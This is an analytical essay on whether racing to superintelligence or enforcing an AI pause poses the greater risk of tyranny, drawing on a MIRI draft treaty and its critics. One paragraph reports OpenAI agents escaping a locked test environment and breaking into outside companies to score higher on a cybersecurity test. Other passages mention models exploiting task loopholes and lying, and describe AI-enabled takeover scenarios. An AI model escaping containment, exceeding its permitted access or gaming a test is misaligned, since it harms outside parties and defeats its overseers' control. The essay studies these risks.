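# Would an AI Race or an AI Pause Carry the Greater Risk of Tyranny?

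## What a pause would require and why critics call it authoritarian

A pause on advanced AI is an enforced halt or strict limit on training more capable general AI models, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Supporters want one because they fear that companies are about to build machines nobody can control. Critics say governments could enforce it only with authoritarian powers. At the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*.

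Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. His pause would exempt specialised systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. Companies could still sell inference (running models they have already trained), make those models more reliable, close security holes in them and help patch critical infrastructure. Ordinary users would therefore keep the AI they have. The dispute is over how to ensure that nobody anywhere trains a stronger model.

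### Why some people want a pause

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust billions of numerical settings, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier AI. Several companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, including politics and persuasion.

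The chief worry is that no one has shown how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's behaviour emerges from training, so programmers cannot find a bad goal in the code and correct it as they would a bug. Current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts. On this argument, a far more capable system with similar faults could push humanity aside permanently.

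Researchers disagree about how likely that is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues think even 10% is intolerable, and point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

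AI companies themselves discussed slowing down in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" and raised unresolved safety questions about AI that helps build its own successors (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, 2026).

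Pacing is a weaker demand than a pause, and the two are easily confused. In July, staff from several rival companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since gone further and proposed that developers agree on common capability limits that would hold until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone. Fauchet (2026) welcomed the proposal in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* and asked whether the companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance.

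An earlier and more sweeping appeal had the same gap. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, in the newsletter thezvi. His objection is fair against a short statement of principle, since signing one commits people to very little, but it is weaker against people who have written down the unpleasant details.

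### What one draft agreement would require

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, wrote a complete draft treaty for a pause. The United States and China would lead it, and other states would join. They want nearly every country to take part because a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused.

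The central limit applies to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues would rather regulate what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit compute, which an inspector can measure in advance.

| Training | Rule in the MIRI draft | Sense of scale |
|---|---|---|
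| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | About a week's work for 16 H100 chips |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors approve the run beforehand and monitor it | At the upper end, two years' work for 16 H100 chips |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Covers every model that predates the agreement |

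These ceilings are low. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts about 30 above 10^25, ten times the limit. The draft is therefore much stricter than a pause on only the largest runs, and showing that it needs some intrusive power does not show that every pause would. The separate rule on further training exists because many of the older models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could still stop people from making large improvements to them.

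For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to provide all the training code, an estimate of the compute, and supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run in writing. During training, the treaty's technical staff could ask for copies of the model and order a halt if its abilities or behaviour alarmed them. Anyone who exceeded the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose. The treaty could allow exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses that the technical body judged safe.

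Enforcing a pause would require the authorities to know where the chips are. The draft's unit of computing power is the H100, a specialised Nvidia AI chip with three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of about that size.

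The limit of sixteen H100s follows from the training limits. At realistic efficiency, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days, but would need about two years to reach 10^24, where the prohibition begins.

States would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. They would update the register at least every 90 days, and they would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving AI chips, even within their own borders. The biggest data centres are easy to find because they draw enormous amounts of power and often appear in public reports. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and below 100 they think the search "may start to become quite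 difficult". To find smaller sites, they would have domestic authorities require owners to report, check chip sellers' records, interview technicians who build data centres, and call in the police where they suspect concealment. They suggest the US government might force owners to consolidate their chips by using its power to take private property for public use with compensation. Large data centres could stay where they are under supervision, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely.

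Monitoring inside the facilities would be continuous. The draft lists resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips that could switch them off remotely. Inspectors might also rerun a declared job to check whether the owner had described it honestly. If they could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to power it down. Further articles ban some AI research and permit military action against outside projects as a last resort.

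### What critics mean by "authoritarian"

The charge predates the MIRI draft. Brian Chau made it in 2023 in *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World. He was criticizing a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that argued for regulating frontier AI but did not propose a pause. Chau wrote that they had independently concluded "that total authoritarianism is necessary" to prevent the threat they saw. This was his polemical reading of the paper. He called the problems it listed, such as the ease with which AI models spread, "all synonyms for freedom".

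More specifically, he expected large developers to capture the rules for their own benefit, and officials in turn to capture the companies and use them to censor or attack individuals. But he conceded that the plan was aimed at AI companies and hardware makers and "at least doesn't include normal users", which matters for judging Hodak's phrase.

Hodak and Chau made somewhat different objections. Critics in this dispute use "authoritarian" for at least three different complaints, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

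One complaint is that the state would monitor people intrusively, watching what they do closely and all the time. That is what "an exhaustive surveillance state" plainly means, and for the AI industry the MIRI draft partly supports the complaint. Scher and colleagues say that the draft contains "elements that could be misused for authoritarian abuse", and they name centralising AI infrastructure, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. For everyone else, "exhaustive" is too strong a word, at least for the draft as written. Its cameras would point at data centres, and a person with one or several gaming computers would fall far below the limit, though governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales so that nobody secretly assembled a large cluster from loose parts.

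Democracies also accept this kind of supervision in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are on site. These comparisons are relevant to inspecting large facilities, but much less so to searching for small clusters, because a few dozen chips are much easier to hide than a reactor. If Hodak's description fits any part of the scheme, it is probably this search, since the authorities would be looking for equipment whose owners might not want to be found.

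Another complaint is about unaccountable power, where a person or body can make decisions over others and nobody can effectively check or remove it. Chau's warning about captured regulators is an example. A pause institution, meaning any body that sets, verifies, enforces or lifts the limits, could be unaccountable even if its inspections were few and polite. The MIRI draft would give the final say to a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Private actors could also hold unaccountable power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", in a speech that Hendrix also reported. An extreme case of such a transfer would be an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by relying on AI instead of the soldiers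 and officials willing to obey them that past plotters needed.

Critics' most serious complaint is that a pause could lead to rule that cannot be undone. Most dictatorships end, because rulers die, armies change sides or foreign enemies win. Lock-in is a political order so secure that no one inside or outside it can change it. Heavy monitoring alone is not lock-in, since a later government can dismantle an inspectorate. An emergency power with no clear end might come closer, and Scher and colleagues expect that the halt they propose could last for decades. However, they apply the term "lock-in" to the race, and argue that the default course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism than their agreement does.

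## The reply: racing to superintelligence risks worse tyranny than inspections do

Pause advocates reply that an unrestrained race to build ever stronger AI carries a greater risk of tyranny than a pause does. Scher and colleagues argue this in their draft, under the question "Won't this plan enable authoritarianism?" They concede that parts of the plan are open to abuse, but argue that an aligned superintelligence might give its developer unrivalled economic, military or technological power. As things stand, a private company would probably build it, possibly in partnership with government agencies and with very little public oversight. Control would then rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals", and little would stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would prevent this and leave time to set up institutions that could govern superintelligence.

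Most of that argument is empirical, but some parts are much easier to check than others. It is easy to confirm that private companies are building frontier AI now and that their executives and boards make the main decisions. Scher and colleagues do not show how they reached their estimate of 1 to 10 people. The claims that a group with a superintelligence could overpower armies, courts and rival companies, and that it could stay in power for good, are forecasts about a machine nobody has built. The one value judgement is that permanent rule by a handful of people would be worse than abuses a later government could correct. Critics who fear that a pause would lead to irreversible rule already accept this judgement.

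The argument also assumes that the superintelligence is aligned, since a machine that doesn't obey its owners would not make them dictators. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI developers will solve alignment in time, so they are warning about tyranny in a future they consider unlikely. This is consistent, because the warning can also persuade readers who are more hopeful about alignment. But the size of the risk depends heavily on how likely alignment is.

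They say less about the danger from enforcement itself. They point out that the US government already controls exports of sensitive technology, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. To prevent abuse of any new powers, they suggest control by several countries, narrow legal authority and transparency, but they don't work out the details of any of these. The precedents show that a democracy can hold such powers and remain a democracy, but they are weaker evidence that it can safely add more.

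### Why even an obedient superintelligence might end democracy

Michael Dickens (2026), in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, gives the fullest defence of the idea that artificial superintelligence (ASI) concentrates power. He argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual bad actor can do too much damage, and that ASI would end that balance even if it worked exactly as its makers intended.

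Dickens imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president could order the military to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence could defeat the military. Congress could order DARPA to hand over the system, but DARPA could refuse. From then on, citizens would have rights only as long as whoever controlled the system chose to respect them. Dickens thinks it would make no difference whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built superintelligence first.

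Dickens's argument depends heavily on the superintelligence winning that fight. He takes this step from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity. He reasons that an aligned one could do the same on someone's behalf, so a reader who rejects the book's argument has no reason to accept his.

Dickens sees two possible ways out. In the first, AI improves slowly, many people control each new generation of it, and no generation can overpower all the copies of the one before. This would be hard to arrange, because the best models run on supercomputers and companies have strong reasons to keep them to themselves. Spreading powerful AI widely would also make misuse easier, and he doubts that the benefit would justify that risk.

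In the other, the superintelligence itself protects liberal democracy and refuses orders that would violate people's liberties. Laws might require developers to open their training to public audit and to train the system to value democracy. But if nobody can order the system to abandon democracy, nobody can correct it either, so a mistake in its design would be permanent. It might also prevent people from ever adopting a better form of government. Dickens says only that neither exit will happen by default, not that either is impossible.

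One reader of the essay doubted that DARPA's staff would attempt a takeover, expected the government to step in well before they could, and noted that Robert Oppenheimer did not take over the United States after building the atomic bomb. Dickens replied that DARPA was just a stand-in for whoever builds superintelligence first. This does not fully answer the objection that most organisations able to build one would behave as DARPA would. The comparison with the bomb is weaker, since Oppenheimer would have needed many other people to use it for him. Another reader thought there might be many superintelligences with different goals, in which case no single owner would be supreme.

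Dickens's argument poses one problem for the reply, because it applies no matter when superintelligence is built. A superintelligence built after a thirty-year pause would upset the balance of power just as surely as one built next year, unless people had used the thirty years to secure one of his two exits.

### Which race, and which pause?

Whether a race is riskier than a pause also depends on the kind of race and the kind of pause. Six months before the draft treaty appeared, two of its four authors compared several of each in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The paper describes four paths governments might take and rates each as low, medium or high risk for several kinds of catastrophe, including "bad lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship.

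| Path | What happens | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government races to superintelligence and seeks control over AI worldwide | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies carry on much as they do now | High | Medium |
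| Threat of sabotage | Great powers hold back each other's AI by threatening to attack it | Medium | Medium |

Of the four paths, a halt has the best rating for losing control of AI and for war, and it ties with the national project and the threat of sabotage for the best rating on misuse. On lock-in, however, it is rated no better than the light-touch path, which is closest to the present. The table therefore does not support the later claim that the default course carries "far greater" risk of authoritarianism. It does not refute the claim either, because the ratings are the two researchers' own judgements on a three-step scale, and two paths with the same rating could still differ noticeably in risk.

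Davidson and Hadshar argued in 2024 that several private projects would spread power more evenly than one government project. Barnett and Scher reply that the present course could still produce massive economic inequality, and that someone trying to seize power could use extortion and similar methods no matter how many developers there were. They concede that several projects may make such a seizure less likely, and call the net effect "unclear".

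The table and the draft can be reconciled if the light-touch path would not last. Barnett and Scher call it untenable, because they cannot imagine governments standing aside once AI can help design new weapons. If the United States then took over the leading projects and raced for military dominance, the default course would have gone from a medium risk of lock-in to a high one, the worst rating in the table. Light touch could also end better, with an international agreement or with defensive technology good enough that other countries' AI poses no threat, though Barnett and Scher are doubtful about the second outcome.

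The risk from a pause also depends on how it comes about. In a footnote to its 2026 summary, MIRI accepts that any safe path probably requires some coordination and therefore gives fewer parties control over the direction of AI. It considers the resulting risk of lock-in "relatively low" if the international community builds the off switch together. The risk is more severe if one country wins a decisive advantage and then imposes a halt on everyone else. If the American government already had the strongest AI and forbade all others to build any, the result might be called a pause, but it would be close to the concentration of power that a pause is supposed to prevent.

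### Force that people can see coming

Even a jointly agreed pause ultimately rests on force. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) acknowledges this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* but distinguishes between kinds of force. In a well-run state, people know the rules and who enforces them, and they can avoid force by obeying, for example by paying their taxes. Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence to work the same way, through force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

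He wrote the essay after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, mainly to distinguish a legal ban from vigilante attacks. The distinction also supports the reply. A company that stays below a treaty's limits has nothing to fear from the enforcers, but people living under a ruler with a private superintelligence would have no such assurance, because no court or army could hold the ruler to any rule.

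Yudkowsky answers the claim that a ban would need a worldwide tyranny with the example of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. But governments slowed its spread for decades without one, and ordinary people never had to take orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency. This example does not settle how intrusive an AI ban would be, and Barnett and Scher themselves warn that AI may require more monitoring than earlier dangerous technologies because the equipment has so many harmless uses.

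Yudkowsky also describes the ban as narrower than it is in his own organisation's draft. He says that for nearly everyone it would add one small item to the list of forbidden things, which is spending billions of dollars to smuggle chips and build an illegal data centre. But the draft's sixteen-chip limit would also catch some university laboratories. A laboratory can count its chips, but a scientist would find it harder to predict which ideas an official might class as forbidden AI research. The promise that people can avoid force by complying is therefore less convincing for that part of the draft.

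A reader who accepted the case for predictable punishment objected more generally that states do not always behave predictably. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and rulers make exceptions to their own rules. Yudkowsky says he is describing an ideal that not all countries reach. He also allows that predictable force can be thoroughly unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest. His distinction is therefore a fair answer to people who call a pause authoritarian simply because it uses coercion, but it does little to answer those who worry about who would write the rules and whether anyone could remove those people from power.

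### When a delay lowers the total risk

Even if enforcement is less dangerous than the race, the reply does not follow, because a pause postpones advanced AI without abolishing it. If development resumes, people will face the risk of an AI-enabled tyranny then, in addition to whatever risk they ran during the pause. Barnett and Scher list this among the drawbacks of their preferred path, describing a halt as "Not a complete strategy".

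A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Let *r* be the chance that racing ends in lasting tyranny, and let *e* be the chance that enforcing a pause does. Let *s* be the chance of lasting tyranny once development resumes, assuming that the pause itself has not already produced one. The world then gets through the pause safely with probability 1 − *e*, and faces the later risk only in that case. The total risk from pausing is *e* + (1 − *e*)*s*, and the reply holds only if

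*e* + (1 − *e*)*s* < *r*, which is the same as *s* < (*r* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Nobody has measured these risks, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of tyranny and enforcing a pause carries a 5% risk. If the pause changes nothing and the later risk is also 20%, pausing carries a total risk of 24%. Pausing is safer than racing only if it brings the later risk below about 15.8%, a reduction of roughly a fifth.

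| Risk from racing (*r*) | Risk from enforcement (*e*) | Later risk (*s*) must be below | Cut needed, compared with racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 47.4% | About 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 15.8% | About 21% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% | About 44% |
| 8% | 5% | 3.2% | About 61% |
| 5% | 5% | No value is low enough | Impossible |

The more dangerous people think the race is compared with enforcement, therefore, the less a pause has to achieve to merit their support. This may explain why the two sides can agree about how inspections would work and still reach opposite conclusions.

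A longer pause also adds to the risk from enforcement, which at 0.2% a year would reach about 5% over twenty-five years and nearly 10% over fifty. The extra time may give people a better chance of lowering the later risk, but that risk also has to fall further to offset the added risk from enforcement. The pause might also collapse. Scher and colleagues admit that world leaders could come to fear a secret project so much that they abandoned the agreement and built superintelligence themselves. Suppose there is an even chance of this, and that the restarted race carries the original 20% risk. With a 5% risk from enforcement, the pause would be safer than racing only if an orderly end brought the later risk below about 11.6%. If the chance of collapse were above about 79%, the pause would be riskier than racing even if an orderly end carried no risk at all.

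Solving alignment would remove the danger of a superintelligence turning on its makers, but it would also make it more likely that somebody ended up with an obedient one they could use to impose tyranny. If, for example, racing had only a one-in-four chance of producing an aligned superintelligence, and an aligned one would lead to tyranny 80% of the time, the risk of tyranny would be the 20% used above. If a long pause raised the chance of alignment to 90%, keeping the later risk under 15.8% would require cutting the chance that an aligned system leads to tyranny from 80% to about 17.5%.

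The answer is very different if the danger includes rule or extinction by a rogue AI. On those numbers, racing would end badly 95% of the time and pausing about 83% of the time, even if nobody did anything about human power grabs. This is why MIRI can strongly favour a pause while saying little about how to prevent dictatorship afterwards. MIRI wants a pause mainly because it fears losing control of AI. The reply about tyranny is secondary and needs further argument to justify a pause on its own.

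### What pause advocates would do with the time

Some of that work appears in the draft's conditions for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a record of success lasting years, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. They would also like a globally monitored project to do the development. They say leaders "may also wish" to require progress on other problems, including the concentration of power, and elsewhere that such problems need attention during the halt even if alignment proves easy. But an optional condition gives little reason to expect the later risk to fall, and leaders who stood to gain from concentrated power might leave it out.

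PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for an international treaty, makes the political condition a requirement. It wants governments to stop the training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI 2024). It argues that even a safe superintelligence would be "too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country". Its *Theory of Change* repeats both conditions. PauseAI's position is closer to what the inequality requires, since a pause that ended only under real democratic control would leave much less room for a takeover.

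However, PauseAI does not explain what democratic control would consist of. It wants every member of the United Nations to sign the treaty, and many of those governments are not democracies. Nor does it directly answer the charge that enforcement would be authoritarian, which none of the seventeen questions in its *FAQ* addresses. The *FAQ* links to *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, where PauseAI accepts that enforcement might need economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action. It discusses the concentration of power there, but as a danger of putting all AI development into one organisation. PauseAI calls such an organisation a "single point of failure" that greedy or foolish people could exploit, and would leave any decision about creating one to international discussion during the pause.

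Pause advocates therefore have no agreed plan for what comes next. MIRI's researchers would like a single monitored project, and PauseAI is wary of the idea. In *Pause World*, the activist Holly Elmore leaves the matter open. She lists power concentration among the things society would have time to think about, and asks how much inequality it can take. Dickens's two exits at least give people something definite to work on during a pause, such as writing and testing laws on public audits of training, or finding out whether a developer can reliably train a system to refuse a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says there are ways to reduce the risk but very few people are working on them. A pause would not automatically change that, but the extra time would help those few.

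A pause might also leave the later risk higher than before. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argues that a pause makes a sudden jump in AI abilities more likely, and that the jump could put immense power into the hands of one or a few AI systems. She reasons that chips would keep improving while training stood still. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, and they could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. Such a jump would rule out Dickens's first exit, which requires slow progress. PauseAI calls this a serious concern, though it also sees strong arguments that such a jump is unlikely. It supports pausing relevant hardware improvements too. That might well make the restart safer, but the authorities would then have to police chip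 design and manufacture as well as training, which gives critics more reason to worry about enforcement.

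## The critics' answer: a pause would put control of AI in too few hands

Critics answer that a pause would also put control of AI in a few hands, because whoever enforced it would control AI instead of the companies. In 2023, Nora Belrose, who led research at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI into how AI models work internally, opposed a pause for two reasons. She doubted that governments could agree on a worldwide pause. She also thought that even if they did, it would do more harm than good, because enforcing it would require global institutions that made permanent tyranny too likely. The second objection is more serious for pause advocates because it would apply even if they got the treaty they want. However, she gave it only a few lines and referred readers to other writers for the argument.

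Critics often treat three claims as one: enforcing a pause takes great power, those who hold that power will abuse it, and nobody could undo the abuse. Pause advocates concede the first claim. On the second, Scher and colleagues admit that officials could misuse parts of their scheme, but not that they probably would. Pause advocates concede the least on the third, although Barnett and Scher rated the risk of lock-in under a halt as medium.

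All three claims must hold for enforcement to end in lasting tyranny, so *e* in the earlier calculation is a product:

*e* = P(great power) × P(abuse, given great power) × P(permanence, given abuse).

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a pause certainly needs great power and that there is a 30% chance of someone seriously abusing it. If one such abuse in six became permanent, *e* would be 5%. If half did, it would be 15%. With a 20% risk from racing, raising *e* from 5% to 15% would lower the ceiling on the later risk from about 15.8% to about 5.9%. The other side already admits that a pause needs strong policing, so a critic who proves only that has added little to the argument.

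### How a ban on training could lead to a world government

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) gives the fullest argument that enforcing a pause would require extreme power. Barnett, who is not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher, was then a researcher at Epoch, an institute that tracks trends in AI. He later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

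He is undecided about a brief pause, but he argues against one with no fixed end that holds back advanced AI for more than ten years. He put the chance that society would impose such a pause at between 10% and 50%. He thinks a short pause could easily become a long one, as some past moratoria on other technologies did. He doubts that companies required to prove their systems safe could do so even in decades, because an AI might hide its intentions from its examiners.

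He argues that countries would have a strong incentive to break a pause. A country that developed advanced AI while others held back might become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens, because each haven profits from undercutting everyone else. The profit from AI would be far larger. He concludes that a long pause would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean going to war with countries that refused to join.

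This government would also have to watch more and more people, because training keeps getting cheaper. Matthew Barnett infers from an estimate of the human brain's computation that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban on chipmaking raised the price by 1,000%, ordinary progress might cancel the increase in about a decade.

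Better algorithms would cut the cost faster still. He cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated that in computer vision the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22 in about five years. The MIRI draft's ban begins at the first of these levels, and its monitoring begins at the second. The authorities would then have to keep lowering the limits or stop people from improving algorithms. Since much of that improvement comes from small experiments and papers that researchers share online, stopping it would mean policing what people ordinarily consider free speech.

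The figures in this argument are less certain than its logic. The nine-month estimate is very uncertain and comes from a period when researchers were free to publish, a freedom the MIRI draft would partly remove. Dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 without matching people at everything, so the brain comparison is a guess about what much better methods might achieve. The comparison with tax havens is imperfect because a haven needs only a permissive law, whereas an AI project needs chips that other countries can refuse to sell. But that difference matters less as training gets cheaper, and nobody in the dispute expects training costs to rise.

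Matthew Barnett applies his conclusion only to a pause that lasts more than a few decades, and says it is uncertain even then. It is therefore a weak objection to a pause of two or three years, but a much stronger one to the halt that Scher and colleagues describe, because they expect it could last for decades.

To show what this kind of police state might look like, Matthew Barnett borrows a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the world must stop anyone from using a cheap and catastrophic technology. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that streams to monitoring stations, where officers can send a drone or a police unit to anyone acting suspiciously. Barnett thinks the pause movement may end up needing such a system to make a pause hold, though nobody in the movement proposes one and he does not accuse them of doing so.

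He says less about whether such a regime could be permanent. His evidence is Germany, where easterners still vote for socialist politicians more often than westerners do, decades after reunification. He expects a pause regime's distrust and corruption to outlast it too. But East Germany had one of the most intrusive police forces in history and still collapsed. The example is evidence that such a regime could do lasting harm to a country's political culture, but it is also evidence against the claim that nobody could end the regime.

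He concedes that he would accept a global police state as the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. He opposes one because he finds the arguments for catastrophe abstract, and because GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult. He and MIRI therefore disagree less about tyranny than about how likely AI is to destroy humanity without a pause.

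### Why controlling chips means controlling much else

A pause could concentrate power long before anyone needed a world government. Another critic, who played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips, points out that the managers of a strict chip regime would hold severe legal powers over something that every industry uses. Inspections would also have to be more intrusive than they are for uranium, to which pause advocates often compare AI chips. Uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips, like electricity, have many uses. The same hardware might run a hospital's software, a bank's fraud checks or a forbidden training run, and inspectors cannot tell which without looking into what the customer is doing.

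The adviser spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The MIRI draft avoids part of the problem by leaving small groups of chips alone, but many firms rent computing from the large data centres it would monitor. Inspectors would learn less about those firms if they could recognise a training run without reading customers' data.

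Who the managers are matters as much as what they can do. The adviser thought creating these powers was especially dangerous while elected leaders in several countries were rapidly weakening the courts and other checks on themselves. A leader who already wanted to stay in office permanently could use control over chips to do it, and the result might be worse than human extinction if it involved enough suffering. The adviser still supports some export controls and checks on chip buyers, and asks only that people weigh the risks of stricter measures against the risks those measures are meant to prevent.

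This is a good argument against trusting any particular government with the job, but it also applies to the race. A leader with the same ambitions could take over a country's AI companies, which would have more powerful models if nobody had paused. Backsliding therefore raises both *r* and *e*, and the adviser does not show that it raises *e* by more.

One reader of the adviser's argument added that a government policing chips everywhere would need its own advanced AI to sort through the data. The government would then be using a technology that it denied to everyone else.

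### Who would do the research under a ban?

Dean Ball has made a version of this objection that does not depend on a police state. In October 2025, he criticised the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition. He was then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and had recently helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball has since joined OpenAI, where he leads a team that works on AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios's *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He now has an interest in the outcome, but he made the objection eight months before the move.

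He worried about the condition for lifting the ban, broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely. He explained why in a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's co-founder, which Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). Ball argued that researchers can find out whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of one and testing them in confinement. Under a ban, "only the specially sanctioned group" could do that work, which would give it a monopoly. If many countries enforced the ban together, he said, the result might be "a global governmental cartel".

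This explains why Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had asked for a permanent ban. Unlike a conditional ban, a permanent one needs no exception for research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, was surprised, because he assumed the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball.

Several people answered Ball, and the newsletter thezvi collected the exchange. The blogger Scott Alexander defended agreeing on a goal before working out a plan, and Ball granted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. Alexander also doubted that a ban would take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark said that campaigners had been right to oppose child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a child labour law is far easier to write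 and enforce. Another participant noted that governments ban unsafe technologies all the time without centralising power, and thought that as much safety was possible with much less centralisation than Ball assumed.

A sanctioned monopoly could be dangerous and still be less dangerous than a race, so Alexander's question needs an answer. Ball did not compare the two risks in that exchange. He said he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and that he preferred practical, gradual work.

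By the November debate, Tegmark had a more specific alternative, an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The law would list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, rather than define superintelligence. A company would have to convince independent experts that its model would not cause any of these harms. He said nuclear law works similarly, requiring a company to calculate that a reactor's risk of meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it starts building.

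An agency of this kind would avoid much of the cartel problem Ball describes, because any company could apply and the agency would build nothing itself. But the comparison with the FDA is weakest at the stage that worried him. A drug company can make a new compound and test it on a few volunteers before the FDA decides whether to let it on the market. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Tegmark believes, building one to collect the evidence would already be dangerous. Tegmark's other comparison, with research on the deadliest viruses, fits that stage better, because scientists may do that work only in special laboratories and with advance approval. Similar rules for AI would still restrict the work to an approved group, but that group could consist of many separately managed laboratories instead of one.

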